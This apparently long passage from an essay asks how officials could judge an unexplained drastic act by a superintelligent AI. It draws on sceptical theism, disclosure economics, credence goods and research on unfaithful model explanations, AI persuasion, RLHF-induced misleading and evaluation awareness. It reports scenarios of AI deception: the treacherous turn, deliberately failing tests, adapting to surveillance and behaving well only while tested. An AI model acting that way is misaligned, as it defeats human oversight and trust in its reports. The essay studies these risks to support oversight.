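Maitzen answers that believers can't identify God's commands without judging what God would want. If a churchgoer announced that God had told him to slaughter everyone in the next town, his congregation would reject the claim because of what the command required. They would be relying on insight into God's reasons, which Bergmann says people lack. In *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Almeida and Oppy restate a similar worry from their earlier paper, that if doubts about human understanding defeat Rowe's no-see inference, they also defeat the no-see inferences people need for ordinary moral reasoning.

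Daniel Howard-Snyder, another defender, gives a reply that doesn't depend on commands. Some moral theories make a person's duty depend on facts that people often can't know, such as all the consequences of an act. On those theories, people are often unsure of their duties whatever they believe about God. Other theories make duty depend on facts that people can usually know, so unseen goods don't create the doubt.

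The officials who must decide whether to reopen the laboratories have one advantage over the theist. They can get instructions from a human government, and they can know what those instructions are without understanding the AI. An order to reopen the laboratories would end the paralysis, but it wouldn't show whether closing them had been good.

### When good behaviour is the misleading appearance

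Danaher noticed that Bostrom argues in a similar way about the dangers of superintelligence. Bostrom holds that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so people can't assume that a very intelligent AI will be benevolent. His critics suggest testing the AI in a sealed environment and releasing it once it has behaved well enough times. Bostrom replies that a misaligned AI could pass the tests and then turn against people after its release, which he calls a "treacherous turn."

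The AI might prepare for this by cooperating fully, or by deliberately failing difficult tests so that people underestimate it. Bostrom also describes an AI that gets itself shut down because it predicts that its makers will build a successor with similar goals. The shutdown in the withdrawal case is therefore weaker evidence about the AI's goals if the AI could foresee what the operators would install next.

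Defenders of God argue that human understanding is too limited for people to conclude that a divine act is bad from how it looks. Bostrom thinks the same limits make it unsafe to trust a superintelligent AI's conduct when it seems good. He also distrusts appearances because the AI may be controlling them. Germs on the doctor's needle don't try to avoid being seen, so a microscope can reveal them. A misaligned AI could adapt to whatever instrument people used, and Bostrom expects a sufficiently intelligent one to adjust its thinking if it suspected surveillance.

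Danaher draws two opposed conclusions from the comparison and doesn't choose between them. One is a reductio, an argument that rejects an idea because it leads to absurd results. If an AI can hide its intelligence, a self-driving car or IBM's question-answering system Watson might already be waiting for a chance to turn against humans. Danaher compares this suspicion to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. People rightly ignore Hume's doubt in everyday life, and engineers have relied successfully on similar inferences from experience. On this view, Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, and cautious testing can continue.

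The other conclusion is that Bostrom's reasoning supports even more alarm than he expresses. People have little idea how a superintelligence would reason, so they can't dismiss a scenario just because it seems outlandish. Danaher argues that anyone who takes the treacherous turn seriously should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already started to deceive people. He adds that scepticism may be more reasonable about an AI than about God. Believers think that God created everything, so everything they experience is some evidence of God's intentions, but people who test an AI see only what it does in an artificial environment.

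Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, objected informally that Danaher's examples were unfair to Bostrom. He said people knew enough about how existing AI systems worked to be fairly confident that none had reached the threshold. Danaher conceded in a summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that he had pushed the point too far, but he still thought people would have little idea what to look for when an AI did reach the threshold.

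The comparison with Hume makes the treacherous turn look more absurd than it is. Unlike the sun, a job applicant has an interest in impressing an interviewer, so an employer can discount the applicant's charm without doubting induction in general. But the a fortiori argument is also too quick, because a treacherous turn could be possible yet too improbable to justify stopping all research. Danaher notes that the case for caution doesn't depend on infinitesimal risks, though he thinks a risk of 5% or 10% may be enough when human survival is at stake. Which of his conclusions is better therefore depends largely on how likely a misaligned AI would be to deceive its testers.

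Danaher also considers the reply that superintelligence would bring great benefits as well as risks. If an AI cures someone's illness, the patient can tell it helped. But the treacherous turn could still come later, so the cure doesn't show that the AI is good for people overall. The same is true of a drastic act that appears to succeed. A country might be free of epidemics for years after the laboratories closed, while the AI used those years to make itself impossible to stop.

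### Why an AI doesn't get the benefit of the doubt

Danaher's summary identifies benevolence as the major difference between God and a superintelligence. God is usually defined as good, whereas an AI could be malevolent or indifferent to people. This difference affects what people can conclude from the possibility of hidden reasons, because failing to see a reason for an act barely changes what people already believed about the agent.

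Suppose a theist is 99% sure that God has a good reason for permitting some suffering, and that people would spot such a reason 10% of the time. If nobody finds one, the formula leaves the theist 98.9% sure. Now suppose officials think there is only a 5% chance of a good reason for closing every laboratory, perhaps because they know how many patients will suffer. If they also had a 10% chance of spotting such a reason, finding none would lower their estimate to 4.5%. The reasons are equally hard to see in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from the theist's prior confidence that God is good.

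Appealing to unseen reasons is no evidence that the AI's act was good, because the same appeal would work equally well for any act, including releasing a pathogen. Rowe made a similar complaint about his opponents. He wrote that their position would prevent anyone from inferring that God probably doesn't exist, even if human life were nothing but agony from birth to death.

The AI's unseen reasons could also be bad ones. Maitzen points out that if we understand value too poorly to doubt God's goodness because of suffering, we should also understand it too poorly to affirm his goodness because of sudden cures and averted disasters. Likewise, an AI's act that looks harmful may be even worse than it looks, and one that looks helpful may be harmful. The officials can't rule out that the AI has a hidden malicious purpose, whereas a theist can rule this out for God.

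The officials may still have enough information to decide what to do. Suppose that closing the laboratories will cause ten deaths because hospitals can't identify infections. Suppose it also has an unseen effect that is equally likely to save a hundred lives or cause a hundred deaths, and that reopening the laboratories would prevent both the ten deaths and the unseen effect. There is a 50% chance that the closure will save lives overall, but on average it will cause ten deaths, so the officials should reopen the laboratories even though they can't tell whether the closure was good.

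The decision changes if the officials have independent grounds to trust the AI's goals and competence. If they think there is an 80% chance that the unseen effect is good, the closure will save fifty lives on average, and they should leave the laboratories closed. With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when the chance is 55%. The officials can't determine from the visible harm whether the chance is above 55%, so they need evidence about what the AI was trying to do.

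## What silence itself says, and what an explanation would have been worth

Officials who can't work out from the closed laboratories what the AI was trying to do also know that it won't tell them. People often treat such silence as an admission. A minister who refuses to publish his expenses, for example, looks as if he has something to hide. Economists have worked out the conditions under which that inference is sound, but they are strict, and a superintelligence might not meet them.

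### When silence gives away the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that buyers can sometimes infer from a seller's silence about quality that the quality is as bad as possible. They assumed that buyers can verify whatever the seller shows them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) uses "persuasion games" to mean situations in which sellers try to influence buyers' actions by giving them verifiable information.

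Suppose a third of used cars are worth £9,000, a third £6,000 and a third £3,000. Every seller has an engineer's report that proves her car's value. She can show it at no cost or keep it to herself, but she can't forge it. Buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth.

If every seller hid the report, buyers would pay the average, £6,000. The owner of a £9,000 car would get more by showing hers, so she would show it. Buyers would then know that a silent seller's car was worth £6,000 or £3,000, and would offer £4,500. At that price, the owner of a £6,000 car would also gain by showing his report. Only the owners of £3,000 cars would still hide theirs, so buyers could work out that any silent seller had a £3,000 car.

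Economists call this unravelling. It works with any number of quality levels. Whenever the silent sellers have cars of different quality, the best of those cars is worth more than their average, so its owner has a reason to reveal its quality.

Suppose the AI closed the laboratories for a good, middling or bad reason, could prove which without giving anything up, and wanted people to approve of the closure. It would prove a good reason, and it would also prove a middling one so that nobody mistook it for a bad one. If it proved nothing, people could infer that its reason was bad. Anyone who says "if it had a good reason, it would tell us" relies on this argument, usually without checking its assumptions.

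### When the argument fails

Some sellers may have no report to show, a possibility the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose half the sellers never had a report, and buyers can't tell who they are. Owners of the better cars still show their reports if they have them. Three-quarters of the silent sellers now have no report, and their cars are worth £6,000 on average. The other quarter are hiding reports that value their cars at £3,000. Buyers therefore offer a silent seller £5,250. Silence still lowers the price, but a seller hiding a bad report gets £2,250 more than before, because buyers can't distinguish him from people who never had one.

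An AI could know exactly why it acted and still have no single finding to show an inspector. It might, for example, have inferred a danger from faint patterns in millions of records. The more plausible people find this, the more easily a malign AI can pass for one that has nothing to show.

Disclosure can also cost money. If every seller again has a report, but showing it costs £2,000, the owner of a £9,000 car still shows hers and keeps £7,000. The owner of a £6,000 car would keep only £4,000 by showing his, so he stays silent and takes the £4,500 that buyers offer silent sellers.

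With an AI, much of the harm from explaining may fall on other people, for instance if the explanation would help someone build a weapon. Only an AI that cares about those people will count that harm as a reason for silence. So unlike the £2,000, which deters every seller equally, harm to others mainly deters the AIs that people would most want to trust.

The argument also fails if listeners can't check the messages they hear. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by sending them. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that cheap talk can still be informative, but it gets vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

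Suppose the right length for the closure is between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely, and only the AI knows it. The AI is more cautious than the government and always wants ten days more than the government would want if it had the same information. Each side wants the closure to be as close as possible to its own preferred length. If the government believed any number the AI gave, the AI would add ten days, so the government can't take an exact number at face value.

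The AI can still give a rough answer. If it says "less than 30 days", the government will choose 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "more than 30", the government will choose 65. When the right length is 29 days, the AI wants 39, which is slightly closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. When the right length is 31, it wants 41, which is closer to 65, so it still tells the truth. With any more precise set of answers, the AI would sometimes have a reason to lie. If it wanted at least 25 extra days, its answer would carry no information.

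People who doubt an AI's goals most need it to explain its actions, but they also have the least reason to believe what it says. An aligned AI that expects disbelief gains little from explaining itself, so an AI's silence is only weak evidence that its reasons are bad.

Finally, sellers have a reason to prove their claims because they need buyers. An AI that already controls the door locks may not need anyone's approval. It would then have no incentive to prove anything, however good its reasons are, so its silence would mostly show that it didn't need to be believed.

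### Why a well-meaning AI might say nothing

The most obvious good reason for silence is that an explanation would be dangerous. In the refusal case, the AI might have realised that anyone with the vaccine's design could work out how to alter the virus to escape it. An honest explanation would have to mention this, and skilled readers would infer from even a vague one that there was something to find. In the withdrawal case, any message the AI left for the operators might also reach the intruders.

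An AI with dangerous knowledge also has a reason to stay silent about some harmless decisions. If it explained every decision except those involving that knowledge, each silence would show people where to look for it. Intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny even false rumours for the same reason. An AI that adopted such a policy would have a good motive for deliberately making its silence uninformative.

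A promise could have the same effect. Perhaps a laboratory worker told the AI about a leak on condition that it protect her identity, and so few people knew about the leak that any detail would expose her.

An AI might also keep quiet to avoid manipulating people. If it understands its audience well enough, it knows which of many true accounts will make them accept the closure. It could decide that choosing any of these would amount to making up their minds for them. This is a weaker defence of complete silence, because people who get no information can't make up their own minds either, and the AI could publish its raw findings without comment.

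Finally, the reasons may be impossible to put into words. Even then, as in most of these cases, the AI could name the kind of reason it had, for example by saying that it had made a promise. Complete silence is therefore somewhat more suspicious than a refusal to go into detail. The difference is small if nobody can check the claim, because a misaligned AI could just as easily say the same.

### How far silence should change the odds

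Suppose that, after considering the closure itself, the officials think there is a 90% chance that the AI is aligned. They also think an aligned AI would refuse to explain such an act 5% of the time, and a misaligned one 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 such AIs, 45 of the 900 aligned ones would stay silent, as would 50 of the 100 misaligned ones. So 45 of the 95 silent AIs would be aligned, and the officials' confidence that the AI is aligned should fall from 90% to about 47%.

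Now suppose that an aligned AI would stay silent 40% of the time, because drastic acts so often involve dangerous information. Then 360 of the 410 silent AIs, or 88%, would be aligned, and silence would be only weak evidence against the AI. Officials who disagree about the AI may do so because they have different estimates of how often an aligned AI would stay silent.

People could easily underestimate how often an aligned AI would stay silent after doing something drastic. Those who use AI systems every day are used to getting an explanation whenever they ask, so 5% seems reasonable or even generous to them. But most of those explanations are of harmless acts, and the emergencies that would lead an aligned AI to act drastically are also the ones most likely to involve secrets.

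The 50% is just as doubtful, because a misaligned AI can invent a reassuring story instead of staying silent. An honest AI with a secret has to refuse to answer. If misaligned AIs usually lied, silence would be evidence that an AI is aligned. The table gives the chance that a silent AI is aligned, assuming the chance was 90% before taking its silence into account.

| How often an aligned AI would stay silent | If a misaligned AI would stay silent 50% of the time | If a misaligned AI would stay silent 10% of the time |
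|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 82% |
| 20% | 78% | 95% |
| 40% | 88% | 97% |

These are the chances that the AI is aligned, not that the closure was good. In the withdrawal case, the operators should also consider that a fault could have both stopped the AI and prevented it from leaving a message.

### How people respond to silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second participant then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high.

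The game met the conditions for unravelling because senders always had a number to show and showing it was free. A guesser who followed the argument to its end would have assumed that a silent sender had a 1. In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many guessers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see.

The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected guessers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. A superintelligence should predict people's reactions even better, so it would know when silence was likely to benefit it.

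Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when participants did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Officials judging a superintelligence would be in much the same position, since they might face one such silence in their lives and never learn the reason for it. But the experiment doesn't show that they would be too trusting, because its guessers knew that the sender could prove the number at no cost and so had no innocent explanation for silence. Officials who learned from the experiment to distrust silence could make the opposite mistake and condemn an AI for being careful with dangerous knowledge.

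### Whether explanations name the real reason

How much people lose when an AI doesn't explain itself depends on how good its explanation would have been. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what caused the decision. They can't study a superintelligence, but their tests of current language models have had mixed results.

Many of the tests use planted hints. The model gets a multiple-choice question and a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If it picks the wrong answer that the hint suggests, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention that. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran such a test on models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often failed to mention the hint, acknowledging some kinds as little as 25% of the time.

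Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, and compared each model's preliminary reasoning with the answer it gave the user. In 10,506 cases the model chose the answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked":

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
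| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

A user who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. One model left the hint out of its answer after mentioning it in its reasoning 94.7% of the time, and another did so 19.6% of the time. Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. When the models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both their reasoning and their answer in 58.8% of cases. When they followed a hint based on stolen or leaked information, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

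Young suggests that developers may have produced the gap by accident, because training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for mentioning what influenced it. He doesn't conclude that the models were lying. His method is crude, since a long chain of reasoning is more likely than a short answer to contain a word like "source" or "pattern", however the word is used. Some models would also have picked the wrong answer without any hint.

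A model can also give a reason that sounds responsible but conceals that it has abandoned its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would follow instructions to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of its reasoning on one set of sources, Claude Sonnet justified departing from the text, typically by arguing that the source was misinformation. Someone who read that reasoning without knowing the instructions would have thought the model was being careful about the facts. GPT-4o more often departed from the text without mentioning it.

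The evidence on the other side comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each one would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

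gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, they achieve a quarter of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same decisions, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests the models had some knowledge of themselves that the other models lacked.

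But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and explained that, on principle, it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

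People could discover that the principle was false only because they could give the model another case. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so people can check an explanation only by testing what it predicts. For example, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the labels "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts.

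Karvonen and colleagues generated thousands of explanations in this way and still warn that many of the compelling ones are probably partly wrong. An explanation from a superintelligence would be harder to test, because nobody can have it close a country's laboratories thirty times under slightly different conditions. Simulations wouldn't solve this if the AI behaved well in them and waited to turn against people in the real world. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured also came from models with no apparent reason to mislead anyone about heart disease.

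An unfaithful explanation can still point people to a fact that justifies the action, such as a leak that inspectors can confirm. But officials who mistook the stated motive for the real one would be badly wrong about what the AI would do next.

### Explanations that convince whether or not they are true

People also have to decide whether to believe an explanation, and current AI systems are already very good at persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a partner who might be human or AI.

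The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

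The AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. That advantage apparently came from the number of claims it made, which fell from about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation to about 12 under the restriction. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had got wrong.

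The effects weakened with time. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. That fading would be too slow to help if officials must decide within days whether to reopen the laboratories. The experiments also concerned public policy, on which people's views may not be firm, rather than an AI's account of its own behaviour.

In an earlier experiment that tested explanations directly, 1,192 participants rated news headlines before and after an AI told them whether each was true. The researchers used GPT-3, which is now very old, and had it argue for both correct and incorrect verdicts. Reporting the results, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that false verdicts with explanations were more persuasive than true ones.

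If a superintelligence were much more persuasive than these models, officials could learn almost nothing from being convinced by its explanation. Suppose they would find its explanation convincing 99% of the time if the closure was good and 95% of the time if it was bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so officials who began 50% confident that the closure was good should end up about 51% confident. Such an explanation is worth little more than silence, and may even be worth less, because officials who don't do the calculation will probably end up far more confident than 51%.

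An explanation they can check is worth much more. Suppose the AI says a dangerous virus is leaking from a particular freezer, and inspectors would confirm this 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If the claim had a 50% chance of being true before the inspection, confirmation would raise that to 95%. Without the AI's help, the inspectors might never have opened that freezer. Confirmation would still leave open whether one leak justified closing every laboratory in the country, and whether the AI had caused the leak.

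An AI that makes a checkable claim runs the risk that inspectors will find the claim false. A misaligned AI may therefore prefer silence, to avoid being caught in a lie, even if it could persuade almost anyone.

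## Judging by results and by track record

If an AI offers no explanation that inspectors could check, people can still judge its act by the results and by the AI's track record. They judge surgeons this way, usually without following their reasoning. This works for surgeons because thousands of patients have had the same operation and someone has counted how many recovered. People who have to judge one unexplained act have much less evidence.

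### What results can't show

Good and bad results may arrive at very different times. If an AI closed a country's laboratories to rebuild them with safer equipment, patients would suffer for a year or more before anyone saw a benefit. Harm can also take decades to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriage, and researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters only in 1971. Anyone who judges by results has to choose a cutoff date, and the verdict may depend on it. A misaligned AI could also produce good results for years before a treacherous turn. Long before most of the results are in, the officials have to decide whether to reopen the laboratories.

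However long people waited, they would never see what would have happened if the laboratories had stayed open. The effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and people see only what happened. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries that had spent much less also had few problems. But those countries relied less on computers and benefited from corrections made elsewhere, so the comparison didn't settle the argument.

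The officials would face the same difficulty if a year passed without an epidemic. Suppose they began with three explanations for the closure and estimated how probable a quiet year was on each:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a quiet year | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closure prevented an epidemic | 40% | 95% | 44% |
| There was no danger | 40% | 95% | 44% |
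| The AI planned to release a pathogen | 20% | 50% | 12% |

The quiet year is some evidence against the sinister explanation. But it doesn't show whether the closure saved the country or was needless, because the year would have been quiet either way.

Officials could try to get the missing comparison from a neighbouring country whose laboratories stayed open, although the danger may have existed only in their own country. They could also run a proper experiment by reopening a random half of the laboratories to see whether accidents followed. But if the AI was right, this could cause the disaster that the closure prevented.

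An act can also damage the means of measuring its results. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious infections a month and its laboratories identify 800 of them. After the closure, infections rise to 1,500, but doctors can confirm only 150. The official figures show a fall of more than 80%, although the real number has risen by half. Officials could still count deaths from all causes without laboratories, but they couldn't tell from that count which deaths the closure caused. In the withdrawal case, a blackout could also disable the sensors and hospital records needed to measure the harm it did.

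### Goods that buyers can't assess

Drivers and patients face a milder version of the missing comparison. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for things whose quality the buyer can't assess even after using them. A driver whose mechanic has replaced his brake shoes can't tell whether the old ones were worn out. As *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out, the new ones work just as well either way, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix likewise can't tell that the surgery was unnecessary. Bad results can mislead too. A wisdom tooth may hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist neglected it.

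Buyers can sometimes learn things by comparing their experiences that none of them could learn alone. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests that some patients had operations they didn't need, though doctors' families may also be healthier. No patient could have discovered this difference from her own recovery. People would need many comparable acts to learn about a superintelligence this way.

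Dulleck and colleagues also ran an experiment to test which rules protect buyers who can't judge what they need. They divided 936 students into buyers and sellers. Each buyer had an even chance of needing a major or a minor repair, and only the seller could find out which. A major repair fixed either kind of fault, but a minor repair fixed only a minor one. Having the fault fixed was worth 10 points to the buyer, and the seller paid 6 points to provide a major repair or 2 to provide a minor one. The seller set a price for each repair, and the buyer then decided whether to trade.

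Without restrictions, a seller could do the minor repair and charge for the major one. The researchers tested two restrictions. Liability required sellers to provide a repair that solved the problem. Verifiability let buyers see which repair they had received, so sellers could charge only for that one. Buyers still didn't know which repair they had needed. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade participants achieved, and how often buyers who traded and needed a major repair received a minor one.

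| Rules in force | Share of possible gains achieved | Minor repair when a major one was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 81% | Impossible |

Economic theory had predicted that either rule would be enough. With verifiability, a seller could charge 6 for the minor repair and 10 for the major one, earning 4 points from either. Buyers could then trust the seller's choice because she had nothing to gain from the wrong one. In practice, only about 4% of the price offers made the two repairs equally profitable. The most common offer was 6 and 8, which made the minor repair twice as profitable, and many sellers provided it whatever the buyer needed.

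Officials who know exactly which doors an AI locked, and when, have something like verifiability. They know what the AI did but not whether the country needed it. The experiment suggests that this knowledge is of little use unless they also know that the AI had nothing to gain from choosing wrongly. To know that, they need to know something about its goals.

Liability helped much more, but it would be hard to reproduce. The experiment's software had data on what each buyer needed and made insufficient repairs impossible, so no court would have to work out later whether a repair had been sufficient. To impose the same rule on a superintelligence, someone would have to know what the country needed and be able to stop the AI from doing anything else. Officials with that knowledge and power would hardly need to judge the closure by its results.

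### When people approve wrong work

The buyers in the experiment at least learned after each round how much they had earned, so they could tell when a repair had failed. People who inspect an AI's work often have to decide whether it is correct without any such signal. This also affects training, since developers commonly use human ratings to teach models how to behave. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that once AI surpasses people's ability to evaluate it, human feedback may reward work that only looks good.

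Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with the help of a second model that predicts their ratings. The researchers gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each computer program. The judges could consult the passages and run the programs on their own test cases.

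After training, the models' accuracy barely improved, but the judges approved far more of their mistakes. For reading questions, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one way of predicting ratings and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the trained models' wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote. The trained models' code was also harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on those tests.

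The explanation for this rise is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the code had cut off some of the text the system needed. A model that can't learn to be right may learn to be persuasive instead. When they re-ran one of the two reading experiments with a newer model and small corrections, the misleading behaviour disappeared. When they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate. They did not re-run the programming experiment, but they found that it had cut short about 35% of the prompts.

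Chandna and colleagues dispute whether Wen and colleagues observed models learning to mislead people, but they don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to do so. The bugs affected how the models learned, so they cast less doubt on the figures from before the training. Even before the training, people with limited time accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong work they saw.

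A newer experiment had a similar result without depending on a training method. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that evaluates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts how far they agreed with each judgement. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They also revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

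At these rates, an expert would approve 90% of correct judgements and 56% of incorrect ones, so the likelihood ratio for approval is 0.90/0.56, or about 1.6. If the AI's judgement had an even chance of being right, approval would raise that chance only to 62%. An objection would be more informative, lowering it to about 19%.

Teaching videos are a narrow subject, and experts might do better in fields with clearer standards. But the researchers simply planted the errors, while a superintelligence that wanted approval for something harmful could choose the kind of error its judges were most likely to miss.

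### What a clean record proves

When one result is hard to interpret, a long record can help. Statisticians use a simple rule of three for records without a single failure. After n clean trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and

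(1 − p)^n = 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n

If an AI has made 500 decisions without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Dividing three by the number of trials is a poor approximation for very short records. After one successful trial, the exact calculation shows only that the failure rate is probably below 95%.

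The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If inspectors caught only 44% of failures, as the experts did with the planted errors, the upper limit after 500 apparently clean trials would be about 1.4% rather than 0.6%. If they couldn't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, they would learn nothing about it from any number of trials.

The trials must also resemble the case people care about. An AI that has balanced a power grid millions of times may have no record of deciding when to shut itself down. Buyers in the credence-goods experiment had a similar problem. Someone who kept needing minor repairs could be satisfied with a seller who never provided major ones, and would discover this only when he needed one. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, without imposing liability or verifiability, raised trade from 45% to 63% of opportunities, but sellers cheated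 buyers who needed a major repair about as often as before.

An AI might behave well while people are in control and differently once it has power over them. This could happen without any deception if the AI's goals had never led it to do anything objectionable in the situations it had met so far. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, illustrates this problem with King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he gave up the throne.

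### An AI that never fails a test

A clean record proves even less if the AI might be planning a treacherous turn. In an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, described in Cold Takes, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money. The child can set any test, but those who want the money understand the tests better than she does.

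Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that an AI is good and would never fail, a 15% chance that it is plainly bad and has a 1% chance of failing each trial, and a 5% chance that it is bad but careful never to fail a test. The AI then passes 500 trials in a row.

| Type of AI | Probability before | Chance of passing all 500 trials | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 100% | 94.0% |
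| Plainly bad | 15% | 0.66% | 0.1% |
| Bad but careful | 5% | 100% | 5.9% |

The testing was worthwhile, since it almost eliminated the plainly bad type and raised the probability that the AI is good from 80% to 94%. But it also made the careful type slightly more probable. Five hundred more trials would change almost nothing, because the good AI and the careful one would pass them all, and the odds between them would stay at the original 16 to 1.

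The rule of three holds for this AI's failure rate in tests, which is probably below 0.6% and is zero for the careful type. But it would be a mistake to assume the same rate once the tests are over.

To behave this way, an AI must have some idea of when people are testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant guessing, and 1 meant that the model always rated a test as more test-like than real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models could also often identify what a test was for.

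Some models mention their suspicions without being asked. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it might be in a test. This figure doesn't measure how often the model knew it was being tested, because a model may notice a test without saying so, and may be wrong when it does say so. Both results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Neither shows that a model was waiting to misbehave, because an aligned model could recognise a test just as easily.

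Better-disguised tests would help against an AI that recognises most but not all tests. Suppose the careful AI recognises 90% of them and has a 1% chance of failing each of the others. Only 50 of the 500 trials then provide evidence, and if the AI passes them all, the probability that it is the careful kind falls from 5% to 3.6%. After 5,000 trials without a failure, it would fall to about 0.04%. So people can use a long record to expose a careful but imperfect AI, provided they keep finding situations it mistakes for real opportunities.

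An AI could escape even this by waiting until it was certain that nobody could stop it, a situation that testers can hardly recreate.

### Trusting a process without understanding it

People trust many things they don't understand, often rightly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) defends this kind of trust in computer simulations too complex for any person to follow step by step. Their view, computational reliabilism, applies to reliable simulations, meaning those that give correct results most of the time. A person is justified in believing such a simulation's result, even if she can't inspect the calculation, as long as she has good reason to think the simulation is reliable.

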